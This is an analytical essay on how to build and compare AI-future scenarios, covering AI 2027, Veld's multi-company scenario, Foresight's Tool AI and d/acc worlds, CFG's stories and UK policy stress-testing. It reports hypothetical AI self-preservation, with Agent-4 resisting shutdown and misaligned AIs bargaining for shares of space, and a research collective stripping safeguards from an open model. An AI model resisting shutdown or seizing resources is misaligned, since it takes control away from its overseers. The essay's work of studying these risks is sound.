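Two unwritten stories would help separate the effects of the slowdown from those of the merger. In one, the committee slows down and the American companies stay separate. The reasoning in AI 2027 suggests that this would go badly for the United States, because by December 2027 the slowdown has brought OpenBrain down to DeepCent's level, and OpenBrain regains the lead only thanks to having five times as much computing power. In the other, the government merges the companies but keeps using Agent-4. That would presumably be worse than the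 race ending, or at least faster, since a misaligned AI would have more computing power. If both guesses are right, a merger helps only when combined with a slowdown and otherwise does harm.

### Adding rivals to the same story

Harms also thought *AI 2027* made a serious mistake in treating one company as the clear front-runner, because racing between companies strongly affects how events unfold. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. He expected the leading laboratories to stay closer together, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal what remains secret.

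*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, is a scenario without that assumption. Veld wrote it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the AI Futures Project published it. He is the only named author, but Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were heavily involved in choosing its events.

Veld describes the scenario almost as an experiment with two "independent variables". First, OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind at the start of 2027. Second, Agent-4 now resists shutdown, whereas OpenBrain shuts it down fairly easily in the slowdown ending. Veld keeps the original dates because changing too many variables at once "would muddy the analysis". He also keeps the takeoff fast, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He says the speed of takeoff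 matters more than the dates, and that much the same events could occur in 2030 or 2035.

He also makes three smaller changes, bringing the total to five. Compared with *AI 2027*, alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion plays a larger role.

At the end, Elaris's aligned AI reaches a settlement with Agent-4 and a misaligned Chinese AI. Humans keep the Earth and eventually live under a world government led by the United States. The Chinese AI gets half of the resources in space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the United States and its allies get the rest. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces the agreement.

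This ending is much closer to the slowdown ending than Veld expected. He tried two others, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination. It could also arise because changes in his design largely cancel out. Resistance by Agent-4 should make the outcome worse, while easier alignment and a more competent government should make it better. The similar endings are therefore weak evidence that the number of companies makes little difference.

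It is hard to separate the effect of having more companies from the effect of assuming that alignment is easier. Veld argues that with more companies at the frontier, at least one is more likely to align its AI. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each company has an independent 20 per cent chance. With three companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent. If alignment is easier and each company's chance is 30 per cent, that figure rises to 66 per cent. Moving from one company to three adds 29 percentage points and the easier problem adds another 17, but someone who sees only the final success might credit all of it to competition. (The companies' chances are not really independent, since Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research.) Veld acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

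A pair of scenarios can also make one side's main argument look weak because that argument barely applies to the baseline. Veld gives little weight to the danger that racing makes developers neglect safety, because OpenBrain spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*, which leaves little to cut. If OpenBrain had spent 30 per cent, adding two close rivals could have done far more damage.

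The world also doesn't stay decentralised. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October 2027, and in November the President sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Veld has varied the number of close rivals at the start of the year, but by the end the United States has again concentrated its resources in one company. His scenario can help policymakers think about how competition before a crisis affects the response, but it can't show how a lasting decentralised world would turn out.

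### Why the first and last stories are not enough

When two things change together between scenarios, a reader cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference in outcome. An example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose a panel scores four stories from 0 to 100 on how well they turn out for people. The stories differ only in the number of developers and in whether the leading AI resists shutdown.

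| | No resistance | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 80 | 60 |
| Three developers | 70 | 25 |

Going from one developer to three lowers the score by 10 points if the AI does not resist. Resistance lowers it by 20 points if there is one developer. If these effects added up, the story with three developers and resistance would score 50. It scores 25, and the further loss of 25 points, which occurs only when both changes are present, is what statisticians call an interaction. It could arise, for instance, because three rival companies find it harder to agree on a response.

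The gap between the best and worst stories is 55 points:

55 = 10 (more developers) + 20 (resistance) + 25 (interaction)

A reader who sees only those two stories knows the total gap but not how much each part contributes to it. The same gap of 55 would appear if the number of developers had no effect or if it accounted for all of it. Adding developers could even raise the score by 10 when there is no resistance, if the other parts added up to a loss of 65.

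For policy, the effect of each difference matters more than the total. On these numbers, merging the three companies into one would gain 35 points if the AI resists shutdown, but only 10 if it does not. A reliable way of shutting down an AI would gain 45 points with three developers and 20 with one. A government that wanted to keep several companies, perhaps because it feared a coup, would therefore have a strong reason to fund research on shutdown. Someone who had read only the two extreme stories, and saw them as a centralised and a decentralised future, could easily credit the merger with all 55 points.

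If the panel also had a third story, with three developers and no resistance, it would know that adding developers takes off 10 points and that resistance then takes off another 45. It would still need a fourth story to learn how many points resistance takes off when there is only one developer.

The number of stories needed to cover every combination of changes grows quickly. Veld's five changes, each either present or absent, allow 32 combinations. His scenario is about 6,000 words long, so writing all of them at that length would take about 192,000 words. Changing one thing at a time would require only six stories, a baseline and one for each change, but would not show how the changes interact. A reasonable compromise is to write two full scenarios and add a page on what would probably happen if each important change occurred alone, which scenario writers have usually thought about already.

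The arithmetic assumes that the scores are reliable, which is doubtful for stories about superhuman AI. Another author might score the same four stories quite differently, or write them differently. An interaction is especially sensitive to this because its size depends on four uncertain scores instead of two.

### The case for changing several things at once

The main defence of changing several things together is that real conditions are linked. An author who changes only the number of AI companies may describe a future that could never exist. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) gives some support to this view. It presents scenarios of the Earth a thousand years from now, written to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. The paper treats politics, the economy, society and technology as shaping one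 another, with none determining the rest. Its reasoning suggests that a story in which only one factor changes will often be artificial, though it does not discuss paired scenarios.

In Veld's scenario, for example, three companies compete for customers and investors, so they release powerful AIs that a single dominant company might have kept to itself. One of these AIs causes the deaths of four hospital patients, and the public and the government become much more alert to the dangers. An author who held public awareness fixed would have to explain why three competing companies released so little, or why nobody noticed what they released.

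That bundle is easy to defend because each part causes the next. The parts can also share a cause. Cheap training, for example, could both increase the number of developers and put capable AI within reach of criminals. The author would then do better to make the cost of training the axis and let both results follow from it. But no such link explains why alignment should be technically easier in a world with three companies. More companies might find a solution sooner, and the story can include that, but the problem should be equally difficult in both scenarios. Veld's greater optimism about alignment is therefore a separate assumption. Veld also assumes some of the government's competence, since the hospital deaths explain only part of its stronger response.

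How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to keep a backup system that works without AI needs to know how it would fare in two believable worlds, and may not care which feature of each world causes the harm. A competition authority does need to know which features matter, because breaking up a dominant AI company changes the number of developers and perhaps how they behave, but does not make alignment easier or officials wiser. The decentralised scenario may turn out well mainly because of things a breakup can't bring about. Bundled scenarios are more useful for choosing precautions against a future than for choosing policies to help create it.

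### Finding combinations that can exist

Scenario authors need a way to tell whether the conditions they group together must occur together or are grouped only for convenience. One method is morphological analysis, which Haqq-Misra and his co-authors describe in three steps. They first state the problem exactly and break it into a few parameters, which should be meaningful and independent of each other. They then list the possible values of each parameter in a matrix, where choosing one value for each parameter defines a scenario. Last, they check the combinations for consistency and remove those that contradict themselves.

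Haqq-Misra and colleagues first build a matrix with an economic parameter that has two values (resources are scarce or not), a political one with four (rule by one, few, all or none) and a social one with two (hierarchical or distributed). This gives 16 combinations. They then build a second matrix for technology and check the two against each other. After removing inconsistent combinations and merging similar ones, they have ten scenarios.

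For AI, an analyst might start with three parameters:

- the number of leading developers: one, three or dozens
- access to their models: users rent them, or anyone can download them
- the main check on misuse: the developer cuts users off, the police pursue them, or there is no effective check

There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The usual way to check them is to compare values two at a time. Most pairs are compatible, but a developer cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded a model and runs it on their own hardware. This contradiction rules out three combinations, one for each number of developers, and leaves 15. The method saves more work in larger problems. Five parameters with three values each produce 243 combinations but only 90 pairs of values to compare, and each impossible pair rules out 27 combinations.

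An author can use the list of surviving combinations to find a pair that differs in only one respect. Suppose the author wants to study open-weight models and starts with a world in which companies rent out their models and cut off anyone who misuses them. The author can't change access alone, because the check on misuse has to change too. If the police are the main check in both scenarios, access can change by itself. The author has to decide which comparison is more useful. Keeping the police in both scenarios isolates the effect of access, while starting with company control also captures the loss of a safeguard that publishing the models would really remove.

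The same check shows that Veld could have changed the number of companies without also changing how hard alignment is. A single company or three companies could face either an easy alignment problem or a hard one, and none of the four combinations is contradictory. But a story with only one developer can't include a race between developers, so any comparison of one developer with several has to allow that difference.

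The check depends on the analyst's judgement. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors exclude combinations with "unlikely" qualities as well as impossible ones, which is understandable when a list is long but risky when the aim is to test assumptions. For example, an analyst might remove the combination of one developer and freely downloadable models, reasoning that a monopolist would never give away its best product. But a publicly funded laboratory or a company that makes its money from selling chips might do so. Concentrated development and restricted access would then always appear together in the remaining scenarios, so nobody could use them to work out which of the two a policy should address.

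## Balancing the assumptions of the two scenarios

Two scenarios can differ in a single premise and still make an unfair comparison if one is developed more fully than the other. Suppose an author changes only who may download the best AI models. The author gives the restricted world a licensing office, an appeals procedure and a minister who once overruled the office and regretted it. The open world gets two pages of fraud and power cuts, and nobody in it finds a clever way to respond. Readers will probably come away in favour of restrictions, although the comparison shows only that the author thought harder about the restricted world.

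Authors can guard against this by giving both stories the same amount of detail, assumptions that are about equally believable, and a comparable mix of good and bad outcomes. Whoever writes each story also needs to understand why anyone would want to live in that world.

### What balance requires

Equal detail is the easiest kind of balance to check. Both stories should cover the same years and answer the same questions, such as who owns the hardware and who can stop a dangerous release. Word counts are a poor guide, because one story can describe mostly remedies and the other mostly problems. If people solve five of six problems in the centralised world and one of six in the decentralised world, the author should be able to name the premise responsible. The premise that nobody can recall published parameters would help explain the difference, but slow officials would not, since officials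 can be slow in any world.

An author can compare the plausibility of the two scenarios by listing everything that has to go right in each, as Wack did for Shell's "three-miracles" scenario. *AI 2027* would do badly on this test, because only its slowdown ending depends on a quick technical success. Bad luck counts too, because a decentralised world that collapses only when a terrorist plot, a software flaw and a drought coincide is as contrived as one saved by miracles.

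It is less obvious that the outcomes should balance. An author who concludes that one world is worse should not invent benefits to offset its harms. But each scenario can at least include the main benefit its supporters expect and the main harm its critics fear, and the author can reason from there.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a review of hopeful writing about advanced AI, traces people's preferences about power largely to what they fear. Those most worried about extreme misuse will tolerate more concentrated power, while those most worried about lock-in will prefer to spread power out and accept some disorder. An author who feels only one of these fears will probably lack sympathy for one of the two worlds and write it badly. Giving each story to a different author would solve that problem, but the stories would then also differ in style, expertise and background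 assumptions.

### The two worlds of AI Pathways

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios in Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025, and consulted a separate group of experts for each. They chose Tool AI and d/acc because people often mention these futures but rarely work them out in practical detail, while most discussion of AI's future concerns AGI, short timelines or centralised control. Both scenarios run to 2035.

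In the Tool AI world, AI systems are often narrow in scope, and they speed up work without replacing human judgement. The scenario assumes that society can get many of the benefits it hopes for from AGI without building AGI, by scaling up tools instead of agents (AI systems that pursue goals on their own over many steps). Automation still moves income from workers to owners. One response is to set up national and regional capital dividend funds, which hold shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to every citizen. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would remain a problem.

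Coordination technologies drive progress in the d/acc world's science, government and infrastructure. Much of the detail concerns keeping things running when something fails. Small neighbourhood electricity grids with solar panels and batteries earn money by trading power, and can disconnect from the main grid at once if it goes down. Software moves demand between the central grid, community batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed co-operatives provide a minimum supply of food. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets (where people bet on results), so that no single institution can end a career. Petrini and Erkers admit a tension they call "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones stay exposed to every grid failure.

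This world is less decentralised than its name suggests. The farms supplement large-scale agriculture rather than replace it. The most successful energy projects stayed connected to the main grid and sold services to it, while people who tried to leave it altogether did less well. That makes the story more believable, but it also means local resilience depends partly on central systems that somebody has to own and regulate.

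Most of the proposals would be useful outside the world Petrini and Erkers wrote them for, though some would be harder to carry out there than others.

| Proposal | Scenario it comes from | How it would fare in the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI systems limited in autonomy | Tool AI | Hard to enforce if thousands of groups build their own systems |
| Capital dividend funds | Tool AI | Workable, but harder if ownership is scattered among many small bodies |
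| Local grids that can disconnect | d/acc | Useful, since grids fail whatever kind of AI people have |
| Local food reserves | d/acc | Useful for the same reason |
| Privacy-preserving infrastructure | d/acc | Useful, perhaps more so if a few companies or the state run the main tools |
| Mixed careers for scientists | d/acc | Little affected by who controls AI |

The d/acc proposals transfer more easily, mainly because local defences need nobody else's agreement. A town can install batteries whatever the neighbouring town does, but a limit on autonomy works only if nearly every developer accepts it or an authority can enforce it.

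The two worlds also have different weak points. One reader, commenting on Foresight Institute's launch post, objected to the d/acc scenario mostly because of cost. The reader said that batteries able to store several days of power are still prohibitively expensive, that farms relying on artificial light waste energy, and that small nuclear reactors may suit remote parts of Alaska but would struggle to compete with bulk power. The reader also thought that most scientists would rather specialise. On Tool AI, the same reader doubted whether people would support it, citing an informal poll they had run on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 votes went to a ban on AI agents. These objections are hard to compare, because engineers may bring down the price of batteries but cannot make governments agree. An author who wanted the scenarios to be equally plausible would still have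 to compare them, and cheap storage seems a smaller assumption than worldwide restraint.

### How centralised the Tool AI world is

Tool AI is mainly about how much autonomy AI systems have, while d/acc is mainly about how widely people share power over technology. A society could fit both descriptions by limiting the autonomy of its AI and spreading control of it widely. The software that balances electricity in the d/acc world is already a good example of a narrow tool. Erkers discussed combining the two pathways in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Combining two sets of good ideas is sensible, but it shows that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, which the two halves of a test should be.

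The definition of Tool AI does not specify who controls the tools. Hundreds of companies might build narrow systems for diagnosing cancers or designing bridges, because such systems could cost far less than a general one, but three companies might also own them all. Erkers's podcast episode associates Tool AI with human oversight and democratic control, but a parliament can oversee the industry whether it has three companies or hundreds.

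Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and contributed to the Tool AI scenario, sets out his own version of such a future in his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He combines Tool AI with caps on computing power, intended to prevent superintelligence, and expects the industry to remain enormous. He also hopes that AI-assisted proof software will let engineers prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, for example that a human can shut it down. Engineers can already do this for simple properties of quite short programs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he adds liability, limits on access and international cooperation to the caps on computing power.

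A cap on computing power needs someone to count the chips, inspect the data centres and punish violations. Aguirre's version is therefore likely to have centralised rules and restricted access, even if many companies build the tools. Capital dividend funds would add some public ownership, divided among nations and regions. On the five features of centralisation discussed earlier, this world would have centralised rules and partly centralised access and ownership, with the number of developers left open. Aguirre was one of thirteen contributors, and others may have imagined lighter controls.

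A reader who treats Tool AI as the centralised half of the pair will credit or blame centralisation for effects that come from limited autonomy. If accidents are rarer in the Tool AI world, this may be because its systems do less without permission. Two versions of the Tool AI scenario would separate the effects of centralisation from those of limited autonomy. In one, a few licensed companies would supply every tool. In the other, thousands of organisations would build their own tools under the same limit on autonomy. A policy that worked in the first version and failed in the second would depend on centralisation.

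### Two hopeful futures

The two scenarios are better balanced in their outcomes. Foresight Institute calls both futures desirable and realistic, so neither serves only to make the other look better, and a reader who prefers one can learn what the other offers without first reading about its collapse. Petrini and Erkers also included tensions in both, which keeps the stories from being purely promotional.

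Most people who argue about centralised and decentralised AI are arguing about disasters, which people in both scenarios have largely avoided. A policy that is valuable only for limiting a disaster will therefore look like a waste of money. An emergency power to shut down data centres, for instance, would cost money and worry civil libertarians in both worlds, and might never be needed in either. Foresight Institute advises policymakers to consider how their proposals would need to adapt in different worlds. The two scenarios are useful for this when a proposal is about sharing benefits or keeping services running, but much less useful when it is about preventing a coup.

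*Mapping Positive Visions* also criticises most hopeful scenarios for describing where humanity ends up but skipping the dangerous period on the way, when AI is advancing fast, institutions for cooperation are incomplete and it is not yet settled who will hold power. This criticism applies less to Petrini and Erkers, who provided timelines and enabling conditions. Still, it is easier to write a convincing account of a town's batteries in 2035 than of the year in which the leading AI companies agreed to stop building agents.

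### Separate panels

Each scenario had thirteen named contributors, who gave interviews or commented on drafts, and nobody appears on both lists. The d/acc group included Buterin, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and people from Gitcoin, Protocol Labs and Open Source Ecology, which are devoted to open or decentralised technology. The Tool AI group leaned towards research, with an economist (Anton Korinek), several specialists in the brain or in scientific institutions, and staff of Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. DeepMind, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had people in both groups, though.

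Sympathetic experts are worth consulting because people who build local energy systems know things about them that an AI economist does not, and Buterin is less likely than a critic to caricature d/acc. But when each scenario has a different panel, it is hard to tell which differences come from the worlds and which from the panels. The d/acc scenario covers electricity and food at length, which may be because a decentralised world needs local supplies, or because the people consulted care about resilience and would have put microgrids into any future. Likewise, the dividend funds may belong to a world of tools, or they may be what contributors interested in economics tend to think of.

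Petrini and Erkers could easily have reduced this problem by asking the Tool AI group to comment on the d/acc draft as well, and the d/acc group on the Tool AI draft. They would then have had four sets of comments instead of two. A worry that both groups raised about d/acc would probably be a feature of that world, while one that a single group raised about both worlds would more likely reflect the group itself. The experts would have had to read twice as much, which may be why so few projects do this.

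The separate panels also make the most striking interview result hard to interpret. Petrini and Erkers report that nearly all the experts they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. This is unsurprising if it mainly describes the Tool AI group, but it is a remarkable concession if it includes the d/acc contributors, who were consulted about a different future.

It also matters what the experts were comparing Tool AI with. The reader who had run the poll found the result surprising, and pointed out that the poll had implied a permanent ban on agents, which might explain the low support. One author agreed that the wording could matter. This author's impression was that people saw Tool AI as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to being locked into it. They seemed to like it because society could get used to capable tools,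 prepare for AGI and build it later. So the experts were apparently comparing Tool AI with an early AGI, and their preference for Tool AI is weak evidence that they would choose it over d/acc.

If Tool AI is a temporary stage, the pair compares a pause with a strategy that has no obvious end date. *Mapping Positive Visions* calls such temporary futures waypoints, and notes that they depend on institutions that can preserve options without becoming permanent. This is a serious difficulty for the more centralised versions of Tool AI, because an agency that had spent ten years inspecting data centres, with the power to close them, would have expert staff, political allies and plenty of reasons to continue. A scenario that ends in 2035 can leave out whether the agency would give up its powers when asked.

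### Good and bad endings for the same world

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, balanced its scenarios differently. CFG's *The future of AI*, by Özcan and colleagues, contains five stories that differ in the speed of AI progress and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Each story splits into two endings, so a reader cannot simply conclude that decentralised AI is good or bad.

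The decentralised case is clearest in the Plateau scenario, in which developers run out of high-quality data and AI no longer improves quickly. By late 2026 developers are focusing on small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. Some companies publish the parameters of older or smaller models, and communities adapt them to their own languages and needs. At the start of 2027 a leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt to restart progress by training a model with five times the computing power used for any public model.

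In the ending called A Bright Winter, the attempt produces only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups close, but tens of millions of people still use coding assistants, research tools and digital companions. Open-source alternatives keep prices low. Cybercrime rises, though large companies and essential services have good defences, and nobody uses AI to make a new biological weapon. The slow pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 they see AI as one tool among others.

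In Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later a company called OmniAI publishes a model that is about as good. Worried about misuse, OmniAI withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and builds in safeguards against harmful retraining. Volunteers soon write their own agent software. By December 2027 a research collective has removed the safeguards without making the model less capable, and altered copies spread online. Criminals use them to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China eventually ban the publication of large models, but they cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Small businesses end up buying protection from the companies that sell closed models.

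The two endings are identical until FrontierAI finishes its training run, and open models are common in both. They differ in how capable those models become. Open models hold down prices in A Bright Winter and arm criminals in Decentralised Mayhem, so the pair is a good warning against judging openness without considering what the models can do. Neither ending is decentralised in every respect. The crash in A Bright Winter leaves only the largest companies in a strong position, while Decentralised Mayhem ends with new central police powers and a profitable market for a few suppliers.

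CFG concludes from its scenarios that open-weight models support innovation and help prevent concentrations of power, but that societies that want those benefits must also invest in defence. The OmniAI story fits this conclusion well, since the attacks do the most damage to small companies and other unprepared organisations.

The centralised scenario, Big AI, gets less generous treatment. A few companies come to dominate after a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models. In one ending, The Agent Economy, growth is strong but workers and ethics are neglected. In the other, Silicon Blackmail, a handful of firms have so much control that even governments cannot challenge them. Neither ending is as cheerful as A Bright Winter. Big AI also has more capable agents than Plateau, so comparing the two scenarios means comparing levels of technology as well as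 degrees of concentration.

### How CFG chose its futures

Some of this imbalance comes from the way CFG selected its stories. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine, each either true or false in a given world. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether anyone has published the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

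Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describe four examples. Three examples each fix the values of two factors, and the fourth fixes three. Applied strictly, these examples would leave 210 combinations, which the researchers then grouped into about ten stories.

CFG excluded worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and this exclusion matters a great deal for the argument about decentralisation. The researchers left these worlds out because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they considered such worlds unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose material for an emergency exercise, but it removes the best case for openness. The open world in Plateau is happy but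 has weak AI, and the open world with stronger AI suffers a crime wave. A reader could easily infer that capable open models always lead to disaster, when the researchers had set the alternative aside before they wrote the stories.

The missing world, open but well defended, is very close to d/acc. A policymaker who read A Bright Winter, Decentralised Mayhem and the d/acc scenario together would get a fairer picture of decentralised AI than from any one of them alone.

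In other respects, CFG's process did more for balance than separate panels could. A single group of twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the project. In the original Arms Race scenario, competition between states led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead act with restraint and settle into a long stand-off, and the researchers wrote a separate ending for each possibility. After DeepSeek and others released competitive open-weight models, the researchers also gave Takeoff, their fastest scenario, an ending with a wider spread of developers.

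CFG also gave yearly estimates for every ending of the size of the largest training run and the score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The figures are illustrative, and the researchers advise readers to pay more attention to the differences between scenarios than to any single number. Even so, an author who has to fill in the same table for each world must be equally precise about all of them.

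### What 2026 did to the plateau

Plateau assumed that AI would hit a hard limit once developers had used up the good data on the internet, and that synthetic data would be too expensive and ineffective to make up for the shortage. CFG's background research had left this question open, so the scenario was not a forecast. In the story, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, and AI agents still lose track of long tasks.

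Progress did not level off in 2026. AI agents can now often complete a full day's worth of programming without help. In June, GO-Science wrote that the most advanced systems had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. Plateau fits the software claim surprisingly well, since coding agents are also routine in its version of 2026, but it does not fit the cybersecurity claim. Serious AI-related security incidents are still rare in Plateau at that point, and the big wave of automated hacking comes only in one ending, at the end of 2027.

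This weakens A Bright Winter more than Decentralised Mayhem. A Bright Winter depends on a ceiling that has not appeared where the story put it. Decentralised Mayhem starts with the same ceiling, but AI soon passes it, and the main events require only an open-weight developer a few months behind the leader and someone able to remove the safeguards. Both remain easy to imagine. In July 2025 the stories gave decentralised AI one good ending and one bad one, but the good one is now much less well supported.

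AI progress could still stall in 2027 or later. But the models in circulation would then be much more capable than those in A Bright Winter, and an author could no longer assume they were too weak to do serious damage. An updated version of the hopeful ending would need to explain how people defended themselves, which they mostly had plenty of time to do in the original.

### Equal treatment and unequal odds

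Two scenarios developed with equal care may still differ in probability. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously rather than argue about which would happen. This is a fair reason, but readers who are given no probabilities may supply their own, and giving both scenarios the same length suggests that they are equally likely.

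For some decisions the odds matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy gains 10 points in the decentralised world and loses 20 in the centralised one. At even odds it loses 5 points on average. If the decentralised world has an 80 per cent chance, it gains 4, and the policy breaks even when that chance is two in three. No amount of balance in the writing can tell a government which side of two-thirds it is on. Events can also move the odds after publication. AI agents are already in wide use, so a Tool AI world would now require companies and governments to give up some of the autonomy they have come to rely on, where in August 2025 it might have been enough not to add more. (Foresight Institute did link its scenarios to forecasting questions on the website Metaculus, which may help readers to follow such changes.)

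Balancing two scenarios against each other also cannot reveal a bias that they share. Petrini and Erkers set out to write about desirable futures, so any excess optimism would probably appear in both. CFG chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and relevant to high-stakes decisions, so a dull future had little chance of being selected. One of its main conclusions is that AI futures without major disruption are unlikely. This may well be true, and CFG supports it with real events, such as the language-learning company Duolingo requiring teams to show that AI could not do a job before hiring a person. The scenarios themselves add little support, because the way CFG selected them favoured disruption.

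The choice of reviewers can have a similar effect. CFG excluded people employed in the AI industry to keep its work independent of commercial interests, but many of the people it consulted work professionally on the risks of advanced AI, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and Tom Davidson of Forethought. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. When CFG warns that AI workforces loyal to one small group could make coups possible, or describes AI that speeds up its own development, it is partly repeating views that people it consulted had already published. A policymaker should not count the agreement as independent confirmation.

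## Testing a policy in both scenarios

Once both scenarios exist, the analyst states exactly what the policy is and what it is for, then works out what would follow if it were in force in each world. The analyst scores the results and classes the policy as robust, contingent or poor in both. Civil servants call this method "policy stress-testing" or "wind tunnelling". The British government has published a set of AI scenarios for this purpose and instructions for using them, so its practice can serve as the model.

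### The UK's five AI futures

GO-Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes the future using six "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important but still unresolved. Capability is how far AI improves. Distribution covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how well open-weight models keep up. Security covers whether AI stays under control and how much criminals can do with it. The other three are adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties.

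| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good news, since a score of 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. Low scores are also relative, and even a score of 1 for capability means that the AI of 2030 is much better than today's.

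The method dates from the first set of scenarios, which GO-Science wrote in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set used five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, rewrote every scenario and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more opportunities.

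Of the scenarios in the set, Transformation Economy is the closest to a centralised future and Open Frontier is the closest to a decentralised one. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. However, the two scenarios differ on all six uncertainties, so if a policy does better in one of them, the reason may have nothing to do with how widely control is spread. Comparing Open Frontier with Slow Burn would be cleaner because they have the same capability score, but control of AI is only moderately concentrated in Slow Burn. No scenario in the set combines weak AI with a few dominant companies.

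GO-Science left British government policy out of the scenarios so that officials could use them to test it. If Open Frontier already included a large British cyber-defence programme, officials could not find out what such a programme would add. The scenarios therefore describe what happens if the British government does nothing new, which gives every proposal the same baseline.

The scenarios aren't completely separate from policy. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, and the European Union have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Public services have also been transformed, which is hard to imagine without decisions by ministers. A team testing a plan for international standards would find that this scenario already included them. The scenarios also include other governments' policies, such as American control over who may use the best systems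 in Take-Off. That suits British officials, who have to take most American decisions as given, but an American official would first have to remove the American policies.

### How officials run the test

GO-Science's manual, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), describes a two-hour workshop, approximately, for up to 16 people. The organisers spend 20 minutes introducing the scenarios and 10 introducing the policy options. The participants then split into one group per scenario and have an hour to decide whether each policy would be robust, redundant or in need of modification in their scenario. They may not alter the scenario to help a policy. In the last half hour, everyone fills in a table with the policies down the side and the scenarios across the top. Policies that succeed everywhere go on a list of things to do now. The group rejects or revises those that fail everywhere, and modifies those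 that succeed only in some scenarios or keeps them as contingency plans.

In its AI report, GO-Science also says that officials should ask, for each scenario, which features would help or hinder the policy, who would gain and who would lose, and what they would need to start, stop or adapt today. They should also separate what their department can do alone from what depends on persuading others.

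The manual doesn't distinguish carefully enough between redundant and failing policies. A redundant policy isn't needed, perhaps because the market has already solved the problem, while a failing policy is needed but doesn't work. GO-Science's blank form for the exercise, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), has "will not work" where the manual has "redundant". A government might accept a redundant policy as cheap insurance, but it would be foolish to accept a failing one for the same reason.

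"Modify" is a bigger problem because almost any policy would work after enough modification, so a group can choose it to avoid saying that a policy fails. *The Futures Toolkit* recommends inviting people with responsibility for the policy, and warns of groupthink and defensiveness about favoured options. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2019) names confirmation bias as a limitation of the same exercise. As a simple safeguard, the organisers could make each group write down its modification, then enter it in the table as a new policy and test it in every scenario. The manual does say that one workshop is "rough and ready" and that a complex policy may need several.

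### What departments have done with it

The best-documented use of the AI scenarios is by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), whose case study GO-Science published alongside the scenarios. DHSC assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would use it. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and examined the effects on patients, staff, equity and other concerns in the same order each time. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response.

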